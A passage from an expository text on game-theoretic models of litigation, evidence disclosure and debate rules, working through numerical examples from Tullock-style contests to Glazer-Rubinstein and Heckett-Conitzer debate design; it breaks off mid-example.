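The aircraft manufacturer with a good design lost because it had no evidence to present. Litigants can often pay for evidence, such as an expert report or a search of old records, or for a better lawyer. Economic models of lawsuits therefore let both sides spend money to improve their chances. These models express the merit of a case as a number between 0 and 1, and the stronger case is the one with more merit.

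These models descend from Gordon Tullock's work of 1980 on rent-seeking, the effort that firms and lobbies put into winning favours. Their central piece is a contest success function, a formula that turns the efforts of both sides into chances of winning. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, make success depend on the defendant's true fault as well as on effort. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, give the plaintiff's chance in that model as

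F·x^α / (F·x^α + (1 − F)·y^α),

where F is the defendant's fault, x and y are the efforts of plaintiff and defendant, and α determines how strongly effort affects the result.

Hirshleifer and Osborne judge outcomes by two standards: low total cost and justice, which they define as the plaintiff's relative success equalling the defendant's fault. This is a modest idea of justice, since a plaintiff gets it by winning seven times in ten when the defendant's fault is 0.7. They find that how far a legal system meets either standard depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault.

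### What cheaper lawyers are worth

The simplest version sets α to 1. Party 1 has merit m and wins with probability p = mx / (mx + (1 − m)y). Both parties value winning at V, and a unit of effort costs them c₁ and c₂. Each adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

- V·m(1 − m)·y / (mx + (1 − m)y)² = c₁
- V·m(1 − m)·x / (mx + (1 − m)y)² = c₂

Dividing one equation by the other gives c₁x = c₂y, so both parties spend the same amount of money, however unequal their merits. If a unit of effort also costs them the same, their efforts are equal and cancel out, and party 1 wins with probability m. Otherwise the party with cheaper effort gets more for the same money, and

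p = m·c₂ / (m·c₂ + (1 − m)·c₁).

Suppose the dispute is over 1,000 euros and party 1's merit is 0.7. Party 2 is a company with its own legal department, and party 1 pays three times as much for the same work.

| Weight of effort | Party 1's unit cost | Party 1 wins | Each party spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | Equal to party 2's | 70% | €210 |
| α = 1 | Three times party 2's | 43.75% | €246 |
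| α = ½ | Equal to party 2's | 70% | €105 |
| α = ½ | Three times party 2's | 57% | €122 |

In the second row, the better case loses more than half the time. This happens whenever the ratio of costs exceeds m/(1 − m), which is 2⅓ for a merit of 0.7 and 9 for a merit of 0.9. The last two rows illustrate Hirshleifer and Osborne's finding that when effort is less decisive, the result stays closer to the merits and the parties waste less money.

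Unequal stakes have the same effect as unequal costs. If losing would expose the company to many similar claims, so that it has three times as much at stake, party 1 again wins 43.75% of the time, even if both parties pay the same for their lawyers.

The order of moves also affects who wins. Hirshleifer and Osborne solve their model both for parties who choose their efforts independently and for a Stackelberg version, in which one party commits first. In the simplest version with equal costs, if party 1 commits first, she spends 429 euros, just enough to make any reply unprofitable, and always wins. If party 2 commits first, he spends only 107 euros to avoid provoking her, she spends 168, and she wins 79% of the time. The party with the stronger case therefore wins more often under a fixed order, whichever party leads, but too often by Hirshleifer and Osborne's standard.

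Equalising the parties' costs, for example through legal aid, helps the poorer party whether its case is strong or weak. In the example, it raises party 1's chance of winning from 43.75% to 70%. For a poorer party with a merit of 0.3 and triple costs, the chance rises from 12.5% to 30%. If the poorer party is equally likely to have either merit, the stronger case's success rate rises only from 65.6% to 70%, so equalising costs mostly spreads the errors more fairly between rich and poor. Legal aid can also increase total spending. When the merits are equal and one party faces triple costs, each party spends 188 euros, and this rises to 250 euros once costs are equalised.

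A cap on effort, such as a limit on pages or witnesses, would restore the 70%. A cap on spending does not help, because the poorer party still gets a third as much work as the richer party for the same money.

### How far money can go

All these figures depend on the formula, which assumes that enough effort can win any case. Osório and Luppi object that even unlimited effort may not win a case with weak arguments. They add that the usual formula gives an absurd result under the English rule, where the loser pays both sides' costs. When α is 1, each party's spending grows without limit, so nobody would go to trial.

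In their alternative, a share a of the plaintiff's arguments is sound, and the defendant can turn the rest against her. A share b of the defendant's arguments is sound, with the same consequence for him. Both shares lie between ½ and 1, and the plaintiff wins with probability

(a·x + (1 − b)·y) / (x + y).

However much the parties spend, her chance of winning stays between 1 − b and a. If a is 0.95 and b is 0.55, she wins 70% of the time at equal costs, as before. If her costs triple, her chance falls to 57.5%, and it cannot fall below 45% however unequal the costs become. How much damage unequal resources do is therefore an empirical question about judges that cannot be settled by the derivation alone.

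Osório and Luppi use their formula to study the effects of adopting the English rule. They find that the rule discourages weak suits, and that in cases that reach trial, the party with better arguments spends more than its opponent and is more likely to win. But both parties spend more than they would if each bore its own costs. A defendant with a strong case may also give in when the plaintiff's case is strong too, for fear of having to pay both sides' costs.

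### Why pay two partisans to search?

In contest models, the two sides' efforts may produce no information and simply cancel out. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider effort that finds evidence, and ask why anyone would employ two partisans when a neutral investigator could look for both sides' evidence. They answer that an employer often cannot tell how hard someone has searched, and so can base pay only on the decision that follows.

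Suppose one document would support the claimant and another the defendant. Each exists with probability ½, independently of the other. A search for either costs 100 euros and finds the document if it exists. If only one document exists, the judge should rule for the party it supports. Otherwise, the judge should split the disputed sum.

A neutral investigator on a flat fee has no reason to search. A bonus for split verdicts would reward her for doing nothing, since the judge also splits the sum when there is no evidence. If she gets 500 euros whenever one side wins outright, she looks for one document and stops if she finds it, because the other document could only turn an outright win into a split. In the quarter of disputes where both documents exist, the judge sees only one and gives the wrong verdict.

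No other pay scale based on the verdict would make her search for both documents. To look for the claimant's as well as the defendant's, she would have to earn at least 400 euros more if the claimant won than if the defendant won. To look for the defendant's as well as the claimant's, she would have to earn at least 400 euros more if the defendant won, and no pay scale can meet both conditions.

Now the court hires a partisan for each side and pays each 500 euros if that side wins outright. A partisan can win outright only by searching. If both search, each wins outright a quarter of the time, so each expects to receive 125 euros for a search that costs 100. Both therefore search, and the judge sees every document.

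The neutral investigator also gains by hiding one document if she finds both, and the judge cannot tell which side she has harmed. A partisan predictably hides anything that hurts his own side. This does no damage if the opponent can find the same document, but the landlord in the deposit dispute had no way of learning about the tenant's camera.

The case for partisan investigators weakens if the court can reward evidence directly. An investigator who gets 250 euros for every document she produces will search for evidence on both sides and has no reason to hide any of it. This works for documents that a court can count and authenticate, but less well where a bonus would bring in many worthless ones.

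### Parties who can lie at a price

Partisans with so much to gain may also fabricate evidence. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) studies two parties who both know the truth, want opposite verdicts and can lie. A bigger lie burdens the liar more. The burden may be the work of falsifying a record or damage to a reputation, and a party bears it whether it wins or loses.

For example, a builder and a client disagree about whether a floor is as strong as the contract requires. Let θ be the amount by which the floor's strength exceeds the requirement, so the builder should win if θ is zero or more. Each party privately gives the judge a figure for θ. Winning is worth 1 + θ to the builder and 1 − θ to the client, and a false figure reduces the payoff of the party giving it by the square of the figure's distance from θ.

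Neither babbling, where the judge ignores both parties' figures, nor complete honesty is an equilibrium. If the judge ignored the figures, the parties would save money by telling the truth, and the judge would then do better to listen. If both parties always told the truth, a builder whose floor narrowly failed could claim at almost no cost that it narrowly passed, and the judge would not know whom to believe.

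In some equilibria the judge always decides correctly, but Vaccari rejects these because they require strange inferences. In one of them, the judge would have to reject a floor that both parties reported as slightly above the requirement. He concentrates on what he calls direct equilibria. In these, when the parties disagree about whether the floor passes, a higher figure from either always makes the judge think better of the floor. A further condition rules out reports that no party could profit from. All direct equilibria lead to the same behaviour.

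In a symmetric dispute like this one, the judge sides with whoever gives the figure further from zero. Vaccari's formulas then give these results for floors that pass:

| θ | Builder tells the truth | Client tells the truth | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 49% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 80% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 96% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The party in the right lies more often. An honest builder with a floor at 0.1 would lose to a client who claimed −0.2, so he exaggerates to make that lie unprofitable. The stronger his case, the less he needs to exaggerate. When the floor is above about 0.39, the client cannot profit from outbidding even an honest builder, so both tell the truth. For floors that fail, the roles reverse.

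Raising the cost of fabrication therefore helps the party with the stronger case. If every lie costs four times as much, the range of θ in which wrong verdicts can occur shrinks from 0.39 on either side of zero to 0.22. Close cases remain uncertain at any finite cost. Truthful reports are always free in the model, but a real penalty may fall on honest witnesses who made a mistake. It also requires someone to discover the truth later.

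Shin found that adversarial procedures beat inquisitorial ones when evidence is verifiable, a comparison economists have also tested in the laboratory. He suspected that his result depended on verifiability, and Vaccari uses the model to confirm this. If parties can lie at any finite cost, some wrong verdicts remain in a direct equilibrium, so an investigator who is precise enough and nearly always finds something will do better than the two parties. The ranking can therefore reverse, but Vaccari does not show that it does so for the investigators courts actually have. Still, the parties in the model know the truth perfectly, which ought to favour the adversarial procedure.

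### When a second party helps

Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) use the same model in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* to ask whether the judge should hear the client at all. If only the builder reports, there are many equilibria. In the least informative one, he reports 0.39 for every floor between −0.39 and 0.39, and the judge accepts them all, including those that ought to fail.

Hearing the client removes most of these errors and adds some new ones. At −0.2, the chance of a wrong verdict falls from 100% to 14%, while at 0.2 it rises from zero to 14%. Sanesi and Vaccari prove that the judge gains overall when the parties are symmetric. More generally, the judge gains if lying is burdensome enough for the added party, who then makes few misleading claims but still restrains the other party.

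They compare competition with the least informative equilibrium because a common rule for choosing among equilibria selects it. The rule requires, among other things, that the judge not read a report more favourably just because a party often uses it. A reader who doubts the rule can also doubt the ranking, because a sufficiently sceptical judge could learn almost everything from the builder alone and do better than with both parties.

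Sanesi and Vaccari raise another objection, that a more accurate decision may leave the three players worse off in total. In one of their numerical examples, a lone party who misleads the judge gains more than the others lose, and total welfare is about 0.2% higher than if the judge knew the truth. This objection matters more for lobbying or the news than for a court, which is not supposed to count a party's gain from an undeserved verdict.

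### Openness that spreads and openness that discourages

Adding a party can also change how much the existing one reveals. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, list *Advocates* among the formal analyses in which competition helps the decision maker or at least does no harm, then describe conditions under which it does harm. Their parties cannot lie, may or may not have evidence, and may have to pay either to show it or to hide it.

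The argument depends on how people with different beliefs expect new evidence to change each other's minds. Suppose Anne thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true and Bob thinks it is 60% likely. Both learn of a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. A positive result would move Bob to 86% and a negative one to 27%. Anne thinks a positive result is 38% likely, so she expects Bob to end up at about 49% on average, closer to her own view. If the test were perfect, she would expect his belief to average 30%. Kartik and colleagues prove that making a test more informative never weakens this effect.

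A party that hides bad news wants the judge to think better of its case than the party itself does. If hiding is costly, a party hides its evidence only when this gap is large enough to cover the cost. It expects the opponent's evidence to narrow the gap, so hiding is less worthwhile when the opponent is more open. Each party therefore discloses more when the other does, and adding a party always benefits the judge.

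If showing evidence is costly instead, a borderline party that stays silent has better evidence than the judge supposes. It expects the opponent's evidence to correct the judge's view without having to pay to show its own. The more the opponent discloses, the less willing the party is to pay for disclosure. When neither showing nor hiding evidence costs anything, each party discloses exactly what it would if it had no opponent.

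An example with invented numbers shows how a second party can make a judge's award less accurate. A claimant is owed 100 euros in one dispute out of five and nothing in the rest, and the judge awards the best estimate of what she is owed. When she is owed the money, she can prove it 80% of the time, but the proof costs her 75 euros. If nobody opposes her, proof leaves her with 25 euros and silence with at most 20, so she always pays for the proof when she can. The judge's award then differs from the amount owed by 7.6 euros on average.

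Now add a defendant who, in 90% of the cases where he owes nothing, can prove it at no cost. His silence is therefore evidence that he owes the money. Even if the judge expects the claimant to show any proof she has, the judge awards her 33 euros when both are silent, so proof would gain her only 67 euros and cost her 75. She stops proving anything, the award when both are silent rises to 71 euros, and the judge's average miss grows to 11.4, because the claimant's proof was more useful to the judge than the defendant's is. The claimant saves an average of 12 euros per dispute in the cost of proof, which a court concerned with total expense might count in favour of adding the defendant.

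The practical lesson is to raise the cost of hiding evidence and lower the cost of disclosing it. Kartik and colleagues mention the 70 million dollar fine that the American road safety regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims. Lowering disclosure costs is less certain to work when disclosure still costs something, because one party's greater openness may discourage the other's. Kartik and colleagues find that lower disclosure costs would help a judge who hears from only one party, but can leave the judge worse off when there are several.

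Better outside information has a similarly mixed effect. When parties must pay to show evidence, better outside information can discourage them from disclosing it and leave the judge worse off. When a party can falsify its information at a cost, Kartik and colleagues find that better outside information reduces the gain from falsifying, because the party expects the judge to see through more of the falsification. A court that orders its own test of the builder's floor may therefore also get more honest figures from the builder.

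## Debates with time for only a few arguments

Most of the models above let a party show all its evidence if it is willing to pay. A judge with little time has to decide from only part of the evidence, and each party will pick the part that suits it. Glazer and Rubinstein study this problem in a model small enough to solve by counting.

Two friends, A and B, disagree about which of two television channels is better, and a third friend will judge. An expert has written a report for each of the five weekdays, naming the better channel that day. A has the stronger case if at least three reports favour A's channel, and otherwise B does. The reports are independent, so knowing Monday's does not help predict Tuesday's. Both parties know all five reports, and the judge knows none. Each party can show the judge only genuine reports that favour its own side. The judge has time for only two reports.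 With time for three, she could ask A for three favourable reports and find for A exactly when A produced them.

Each of the five days belongs to A or B, which makes 32 possible states, and the judge considers them equally likely. In each state, the parties play a zero-sum game under her decision rule. The rule's mistake in that state is the probability that the wrong party wins. A rule's score is the sum of these probabilities over all 32 states, so a score of 3 means an error rate of about 9%.

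A judge who ignored her friends and read two reports herself would make 10 mistakes, because the two would disagree half the time and she would have to guess. Debates use the same two reports as follows:

| Procedure | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| A shows any two days | 10 |
| A shows two neighbouring days, counting Friday and Monday as neighbours | 5 |
| A shows two of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or both Thursday and Friday | 4 |
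| A and B show one day each at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| A shows one day and B replies with one, under the best rule | 3 |

### Without a reply

If any two days are enough for A to win, A wins wrongly in all ten states in which exactly two days are A's. If the two days must be neighbours, A wins wrongly in only five of those states. A still wins every case it should, because any three days on a circle of five include two neighbours.

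The rule with four mistakes works the same way. If A has three days, at least two must fall in the same part of the week. Only four pairs satisfy the rule, and A wins wrongly when it has one of those pairs and no other days.

No rule for a single speaker makes fewer than four mistakes. Each pair of days that the judge accepts causes one mistake, in the state where A has exactly those two days. It also lets A win in three of the ten states where A has exactly three days and deserves to win. Three accepted pairs therefore cover at most nine of those ten states, so there is at least one more mistake, for a total of at least four. Accepting fewer pairs leaves more of the ten states uncovered.

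When both parties show a day at the same time, one of the best rules is that B wins if B's day is next to A's on the circle. Suppose A has only Monday and Tuesday. B can beat Monday with Friday and Tuesday with Wednesday, but must choose without seeing A's day. Each party therefore picks between its two days by coin toss, and A wins half the time with the weaker case. Ten states end this way, and because each is decided wrongly half the time, they count as five mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for simultaneous debate makes fewer.

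### With a reply

Now A shows one day and B, having seen it, replies with one. Under the best rule that Glazer and Rubinstein give, B wins only with these replies:

| A opens with | B wins by replying with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose A has Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday, so A ought to win. A opens with Tuesday. B would need Wednesday or Friday to answer it and has neither, so A wins. A has to choose the right opening, since B could answer Wednesday with Thursday, and Friday with either of B's days.

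If A has only Monday and Tuesday, A opens with Monday. B could answer only with Tuesday, but that report also favours A, so B loses despite having three reports in its favour. The same happens if A has only Wednesday and Thursday. The third mistake occurs when A has Monday, Wednesday and Friday. B can answer each of them with Tuesday or Thursday, so A loses despite having three reports. The rule gives the right verdict in the other 29 states, including every state where one party has four or five days.

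Under this rule, an opening argument amounts to a larger claim than it can prove by itself. By opening with Tuesday, A in effect claims Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday, and B can refute the claim by showing either Wednesday or Friday. If B shows neither, that confirms two facts the judge had no time to hear, whereas a single speaker can establish at most the two days it shows.

The rule still makes mistakes because A has only five openings, and there are ten ways to have exactly three days. In the table, the openings Monday and Wednesday are each claims to two days, and each covers three of the ten states. The other three openings are claims to three days, and each covers one state. Together the five openings cover nine states, so the rule makes three mistakes, one for the state left out and one for each of the two-day claims. With one two-day claim and four three-day claims, A would cover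 at most seven states, and the rule would make at least four mistakes. Three two-day claims would cause three mistakes by themselves.

### Why the same reply can win and lose

One might naturally expect the judge to rank the arguments by strength. Glazer and Rubinstein call one version of this idea the debate consistency principle. Under this principle, if x wins when B answers it with y, then y cannot also win when B answers it with x. Their later version requires that exactly one of any two arguments be a good reply to the other.

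The best rule violates this condition, because Monday wins when it opens and Wednesday is the reply, and Wednesday also wins when it opens and Monday is the reply. Thursday and Friday violate the later version in the opposite way, since whichever of them is the reply wins.

Other rules also make only three mistakes, but all of them break the principle. A rule this good has at most eight winning replies, as in the table, while five days form ten pairs. At least two pairs therefore contain no winning reply in either order. Glazer and Rubinstein's main claim is that, of the three procedures, only debate with a reply can be optimal, and that every optimal rule violates the principle. (A variant in which A's opening determines who speaks next also gets down to three mistakes.)

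The same reply can be stronger after one opening than after another, because the judge also learns from what B did not show. If A opens with Monday and B answers with Wednesday, the judge can infer that B doesn't have Tuesday. A is then ahead by two days to one, with two days unknown, and has the majority in three of the four remaining states. If A opens with Tuesday and B answers with Wednesday, the judge can infer that B has Monday, because A would have opened with Monday if A had both Monday and Tuesday. She can also infer that B has Thursday or Friday, since otherwise A would have won by opening with Thursday. B therefore certainly has the majority.

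In both exchanges, the rule's verdict is also the one more likely to be correct. Glazer and Rubinstein find an equilibrium in which this is true after every exchange, so a judge who had not committed to the rule in advance could still follow it.

But the debate has another equilibrium with seven mistakes, which they consider particularly natural. A opens with the first day that favours A, and B answers with the next day that favours B. The judge treats skipped days as admissions, counts the days she can now assign and gives ties to A. If only Monday and Tuesday favour A, A opens with Monday and B answers with Wednesday. The judge correctly concludes that Tuesday favours A, counts two days to one and finds for A, the wrong party. Announcing the better rule beforehand would prevent this, as it did with the café owner's receipt.

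### What students thought was a good reply

Glazer and Rubinstein tested a guess about how people argue on students at Tel Aviv University. In one question, the student wants to show that education has improved in most capital cities. An opponent proves that it has got worse in Bangkok, and the student has time to reply with only one city where it has improved. Of 38 students, 50% chose Manila, while Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels each drew at most 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 other students chose Brussels.

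Students may have assumed that neighbouring countries have similar schools, in which case Manila really would be better evidence about Bangkok's region. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore also asked about the television channels. The opponent quotes Tuesday's report, and the student can answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% of 58 students preferred Wednesday's. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, they add a question about a band. One friend praises the musician on the far left, and about 66% of students thought it more persuasive to criticise the musician next to him than the one fourth from the left.

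These majorities are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak evidence for the theory. The students chose replies as debaters, and nobody measured whether listeners found those replies more convincing. Some students may have picked Wednesday only because it comes after Tuesday. Even if listeners treat a skipped day as an admission, that habit fits the equilibrium with seven mistakes at least as well as the rule with three. Glazer and Rubinstein say that more experiments are needed.

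### Whether the judge has to promise

The equivalence theorem for evidence games does not apply when time is limited. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) prove a similar result for that case, in a model with one speaker and a judge who can only accept or reject.

Suppose a job applicant has a rank between 0 and 1 for each of two past tasks, where 1 is the best in the population. All ranks are equally likely, and the two are independent. The employer wants to hire the applicant if the ranks average at least ½, but she has time to look at only one, so the applicant shows the better one. If she hires anyone who shows a rank above ½, she is wrong 25% of the time. The best rule is to require a rank of at least ⅔, which reduces the error rate to 16.7%.

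She doesn't have to promise to keep to this threshold. If an applicant shows a rank of 0.6, she infers that the other rank is somewhere between 0 and 0.6. The applicant deserves the job if that other rank is at least 0.4, and the probability of this is only one in three. The probability reaches one half when the applicant shows ⅔, and above that it favours hiring.

Glazer and Rubinstein show that when the number of states is finite and the verdict is yes or no, every optimal rule is part of some equilibrium even if the judge can't commit to the rule in advance. She also gains nothing by randomizing her verdict. Committing may still help her avoid worse equilibria.

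The result can fail when there are three possible decisions. Their counterexample can be recast as a hiring problem in which 40% of candidates are suited to a senior post and 60% to a junior one. Every candidate prefers the senior post to the junior one, and either post to none. Senior candidates have only certificate X, junior candidates have both X and Y, and each candidate can show only one certificate. The employer gets 1 for putting a candidate in the right post, −1 for the wrong post and 0 for hiring nobody.

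Her best promise is to give the junior post to anyone who shows Y and reject anyone who shows X. Junior candidates then show Y, and she gets 0.6 on average. But only senior candidates now show X, so she would like to break her promise and hire them. If junior candidates expected that, they would show X too. Without a promise, she gets only 0.2 in every equilibrium.

*Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion* (Sher, 2011) identifies concavity as the critical condition, with a yes-or-no verdict as a special case. Roughly, each step toward a decision the party prefers must help the judge less, or harm the judge more, than the step before. The employer's problem violates this condition because moving a senior candidate from no job to the junior post lowers the employer's payoff by 1, while moving the same candidate from the junior post to the senior post raises it by 2.

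Randomness becomes useful if the judge chooses what to check. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker who can say anything and a judge who can verify one fact. Suppose the speaker should win only if at least two of three facts are favourable. The speaker names two facts as favourable, and the judge checks one of them at random. A speaker with only one favourable fact then wins half the time, so the judge makes an expected total of 1.5 mistakes across the eight possible states. If she doesn't randomise, she makes at least two.

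For problems with two facts, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that there is an optimal rule the judge is willing to follow even if she has not committed to it in advance. In the equilibrium they construct, a lie is equally likely to concern either fact whenever she is supposed to toss a coin, so she has no reason to replace the toss with a check of her own choosing.

### How far five reports generalise

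Glazer and Rubinstein say they are not offering a general theory of debate, and Heckett and Conitzer take up the broader problem of designing a rule for choosing the winner. A small change to Glazer and Rubinstein's example can undo their main claim. With three days instead of five, the judge can always reach the right verdict by hearing one speaker show two days, so the judge doesn't need an opponent. A debate with a reply also always gives the right verdict if Tuesday counts as an answer to Monday, Wednesday to Tuesday, and Monday to Wednesday, and this rule obeys the consistency principle.

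The best rule for five days is also hard to state in ordinary language. In their later note, Glazer and Rubinstein find the best rules available to a judge with a limited vocabulary. Translated into weekdays, three of their results are:

| B must reply with a day that is | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| In the same part of the week as A's (Monday to Wednesday, or Thursday and Friday) | 7 |
| Next to A's, with Monday and Friday no longer neighbours | 5 |
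| Later than A's | 10 |

Under the last rule, A wins exactly when Friday is A's, so the other four days don't matter. All three rules do worse than the single-speaker rule that makes four mistakes, which also needs only the two parts of the week. If the rule has to be simple enough to remember, the judge may do better without hearing B. This is less of a problem if the court can print the rule as a table.

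*Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, by Chevaleyre and Maudet, considers more aspects with a single speaker. One rule it tests divides 21 aspects into seven groups of three and requires the speaker to show that all three in some group are favourable. The paper reports an error rate of 21%, but an exact count gives 27.5%. Accepting any three favourable aspects, regardless of group, would be wrong almost half the time, since nearly every speaker has three.

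Chevaleyre and Maudet leave debates with replies for later work, but letting an opponent reply would save time here. If A shows one aspect and B must answer with another from the same group, A wins in the same states as before, and the judge hears at most two arguments instead of three.

Keeping a debate short may also do less harm when some arguments carry more weight than others. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), the parties show their strongest evidence first, so no later piece can be stronger than the latest one. If a party's latest argument had a strength of 2 and three rounds remain, that party can gain at most 6 more, so a judge can stop the debate if it is more than 6 behind. This limit is much less useful when all arguments are equally strong, because the last one could matter as much as the first.

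The most important assumption is that parties can only show reports. Glazer and Rubinstein note that the judge makes no mistakes if A may name three days without showing their reports and B wins by showing that one of them is B's. A can do this safely only if it has at least three days, since otherwise it has to include a false one, and B knows which it is. The judge reads at most one report. The same method would work with 21 aspects if A named 11. Letting a party truthfully concede a day also removes every mistake, because the five possible concessions give A five more openings, enough to cover all ten states.

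The accuracy of the rule that lets A name three days depends mainly on B's knowledge. If the judge instead checked one of the three at random, a party with two days would succeed with the false claim two times in three, and the rule would make 8.3 mistakes. The rule still does well when B can produce each favourable report only 80% of the time, provided A doesn't know which ones are missing. A party with two days then succeeds one time in five, and the total is 2.2 mistakes, still fewer than three.

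## Rules that favour the side with more arguments available

Glazer and Rubinstein describe a conversation about an election with ten voters. A speaker who wants to convince you that candidate A will win names three of A's supporters. This is weak evidence, because the speaker could name three even if A had no others. You could instead ask for three supporters who are next to each other in alphabetical order. If A's supporters are scattered at random through the list, the speaker can meet this request 7% of the time when A has three supporters and 97% of the time when A has seven. Alphabetical order has nothing to do with the election, but a speaker with more supporters to choose from is more likely to find three that fit.

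The rule about neighbouring days in the five-day dispute worked for the same reason. Heckett and Conitzer develop the idea into general methods for choosing between two parties and prove limits on how often each method picks the wrong party.

In their minimum wage example, a politician wants to know whether past increases have gone with higher or lower productivity. She recognises 200 historical periods, such as "Japan, 1960–1980", and believes that 40 of them contain an increase. Of these 40, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but she does not know which economist has the 32. She has time to check four examples from each, and an economist who submits a false example loses at once. Both can easily find four genuine examples, so she learns nothing just from seeing four from each side.

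### The game, the rule and its error

A debate game in this model starts with a list of possible scenarios, giving the probability of each, the moves each party has, and which party ought to win. A move here is a selection of four examples, so the economist with 32 examples has 35,960 moves and the one with 8 has 70. Each party can also do nothing.

The politician announces a rule that gives each economist's probability of winning for every pair of moves. The economists then move at the same time. The rule's error is the probability that the economist who ought to lose wins, averaged over the scenarios, with each economist equally likely to be the one with more examples.

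There are about 65 million ways to choose four periods out of 200, so a complete rule is a table with about 65 million rows and as many columns. The model also covers debates with several rounds if each move is a plan for the whole debate, but the table is then even larger.

### Ranking the options at random

Suppose neither economist knows which examples the other has. The politician publishes a single random ranking of all the selections that either economist might submit. Whoever submits the higher-ranked selection wins.

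Each economist should submit the highest-ranked selection available, whatever the other does. The wrong economist wins only if the best of all 36,030 available selections is one of that economist's 70. Since every selection is equally likely to rank highest, the error is

70 / (35,960 + 70) ≈ 0.19%.

This is an average over all possible rankings, so at least one ranking does as well or better.

If the politician had a list of the 40 relevant cases and read eight at random, she would back the wrong economist about 2% of the time. With the debate, she would make that mistake a tenth as often for the same amount of reading. She can also check the higher-ranked selection first and stop if all four examples are genuine.

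Asking for several examples at once greatly increases the advantage of having more to choose from:

| Examples from each economist | Selections on the right side | Selections on the wrong side | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.19% |

If she had time to hear nine examples from one economist, she would not need a ranking, because only the economist who is right could produce nine. The method is also much less accurate when the evidence is more balanced. With four examples from each economist, the error is 15% if the 40 cases split 24 to 16, and 39% if they split 21 to 19.

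### Highlighting options at random

If the economists know each other's examples, as two experts on the same history might, the politician can do better:

1. For each economist separately, she highlights every selection with a probability of about 0.45%.
2. For every pair made up of one highlighted selection from each economist, she tosses a coin to decide which of the two wins, and publishes the result.
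3. A highlighted selection beats one that is not highlighted. If neither is highlighted, she tosses a coin after the debate.

On average, the right economist has 162 highlighted selections and the wrong one has 0.3. The wrong economist has none in 73% of cases, one in 23% and two or more in 4%. When the wrong economist has none, the right one wins with any highlighted selection.

Suppose the wrong economist has two. Any given highlighted selection on the right side beats both with probability ¼, so the chance that all 162 fail to do so is (¾)^162, which is practically zero. In general, if the right economist has X highlighted selections and the wrong one has Y, the chance that the right economist has no sure win is

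(1 − 2^−Y)^X.

Heckett and Conitzer show that the average error is at most 0.0035%, which gives an accuracy of at least 99.99%. Their limit is cautious, since averaging the formula directly over the likely values of X and Y gives about two errors in ten million.

The economist who is right must know which highlighted selections the other side has, because a selection that beats one of them may lose to another. Otherwise, they would lose about half of the 27% of cases in which the other side has at least one. The overall error would then be more than 13%, far higher than under the ranking.

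To set the rate of highlighting well, the politician has to know roughly how many options the weaker side has. If she highlighted everything, the wrong economist would have 70 selections available, and almost certainly one of them would beat whatever the right economist submitted. The second step requires about 85 billion coin tosses, so in practice a computer would have to generate the results and help the economists search them.

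### How fast the errors fall

If the right party has r times as many options as the wrong one, the ranking's error is 1/(r + 1), so multiplying r by ten cuts the error to about a tenth. With highlighting, the error falls faster than any fixed power of 1/r. The table gives the ranking's error and an upper limit on the error with highlighting, calculated from the formula above for parties with many options and a well-chosen rate of highlighting.

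| Ratio of options | Random ranking | Random highlighting, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.013% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.000001% |

The gap reflects the value of knowing the opponent's options, and a better rule could not always close it. Heckett and Conitzer construct a game in which the right party has all m moves and the wrong party has a random n of them, but the right party doesn't know which. The wrong party can imitate an opponent who has every move. It picks a move as that opponent would, then plays the move if it has it and does nothing otherwise. It has the move in a fraction n/m of cases, which guarantees an average error of at least n/(2m) under any rule. With 100 moves against 10, no rule gets below 5%, and the ranking's error is 9.1%. In these games, the ranking's error is never more than twice the minimum.

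Knowing the opponent's moves does not help much when the two sides have almost the same number of moves. In the version of this game where the parties know each other's moves, a wrong party with 90% as many moves as the right one wins at least 40% of the time under any rule.

### Looking for a rule without errors

Both methods accept a small error. A politician who wants to design an error-free rule faces a harder problem, because deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Maher found the same kind of difficulty for a party searching for a winning move, but here the politician faces it.

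The proof again starts from satisfiability, with its variables and its list of conditions, and builds a game with two kinds of scenario:

- For each variable, there is a scenario in which party 1 ought to win. Party 1 can say that the variable is true or that it is false. Party 2 can cite this variable as the one that meets any of the conditions.
- For each condition, there is a scenario in which party 2 ought to win. Party 2 can cite any variable in that condition as the one that meets it. Party 1 can give any of those variables the value that would not meet it.

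An error-free rule must let party 1 win every variable scenario, so each variable must have a value that always wins there. The rule must also let party 2 win every condition scenario by citing some variable. These requirements conflict if the cited variable's winning value fails to meet the condition. An error-free rule therefore exists exactly when some choice of values meets all the conditions.

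This result matters little for the ranking and highlighting methods, which avoid the search. It also concerns the worst case. Calculating the error of a given rule is fast relative to the size of the game's description, but the full description of the economists' game is enormous. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how to describe such games compactly and when the parties could find good moves in them.

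### When more options make things worse

Giving more arguments to the party that is right can, counterintuitively, increase the error if the parties' options are private, but it never does if they know each other's options.

Suppose the wrong party has one move, which is equally likely to be rock, paper or scissors, and the right party has only the move that beats it. Under the usual rules of the game, the right party always wins, without having to choose between moves.

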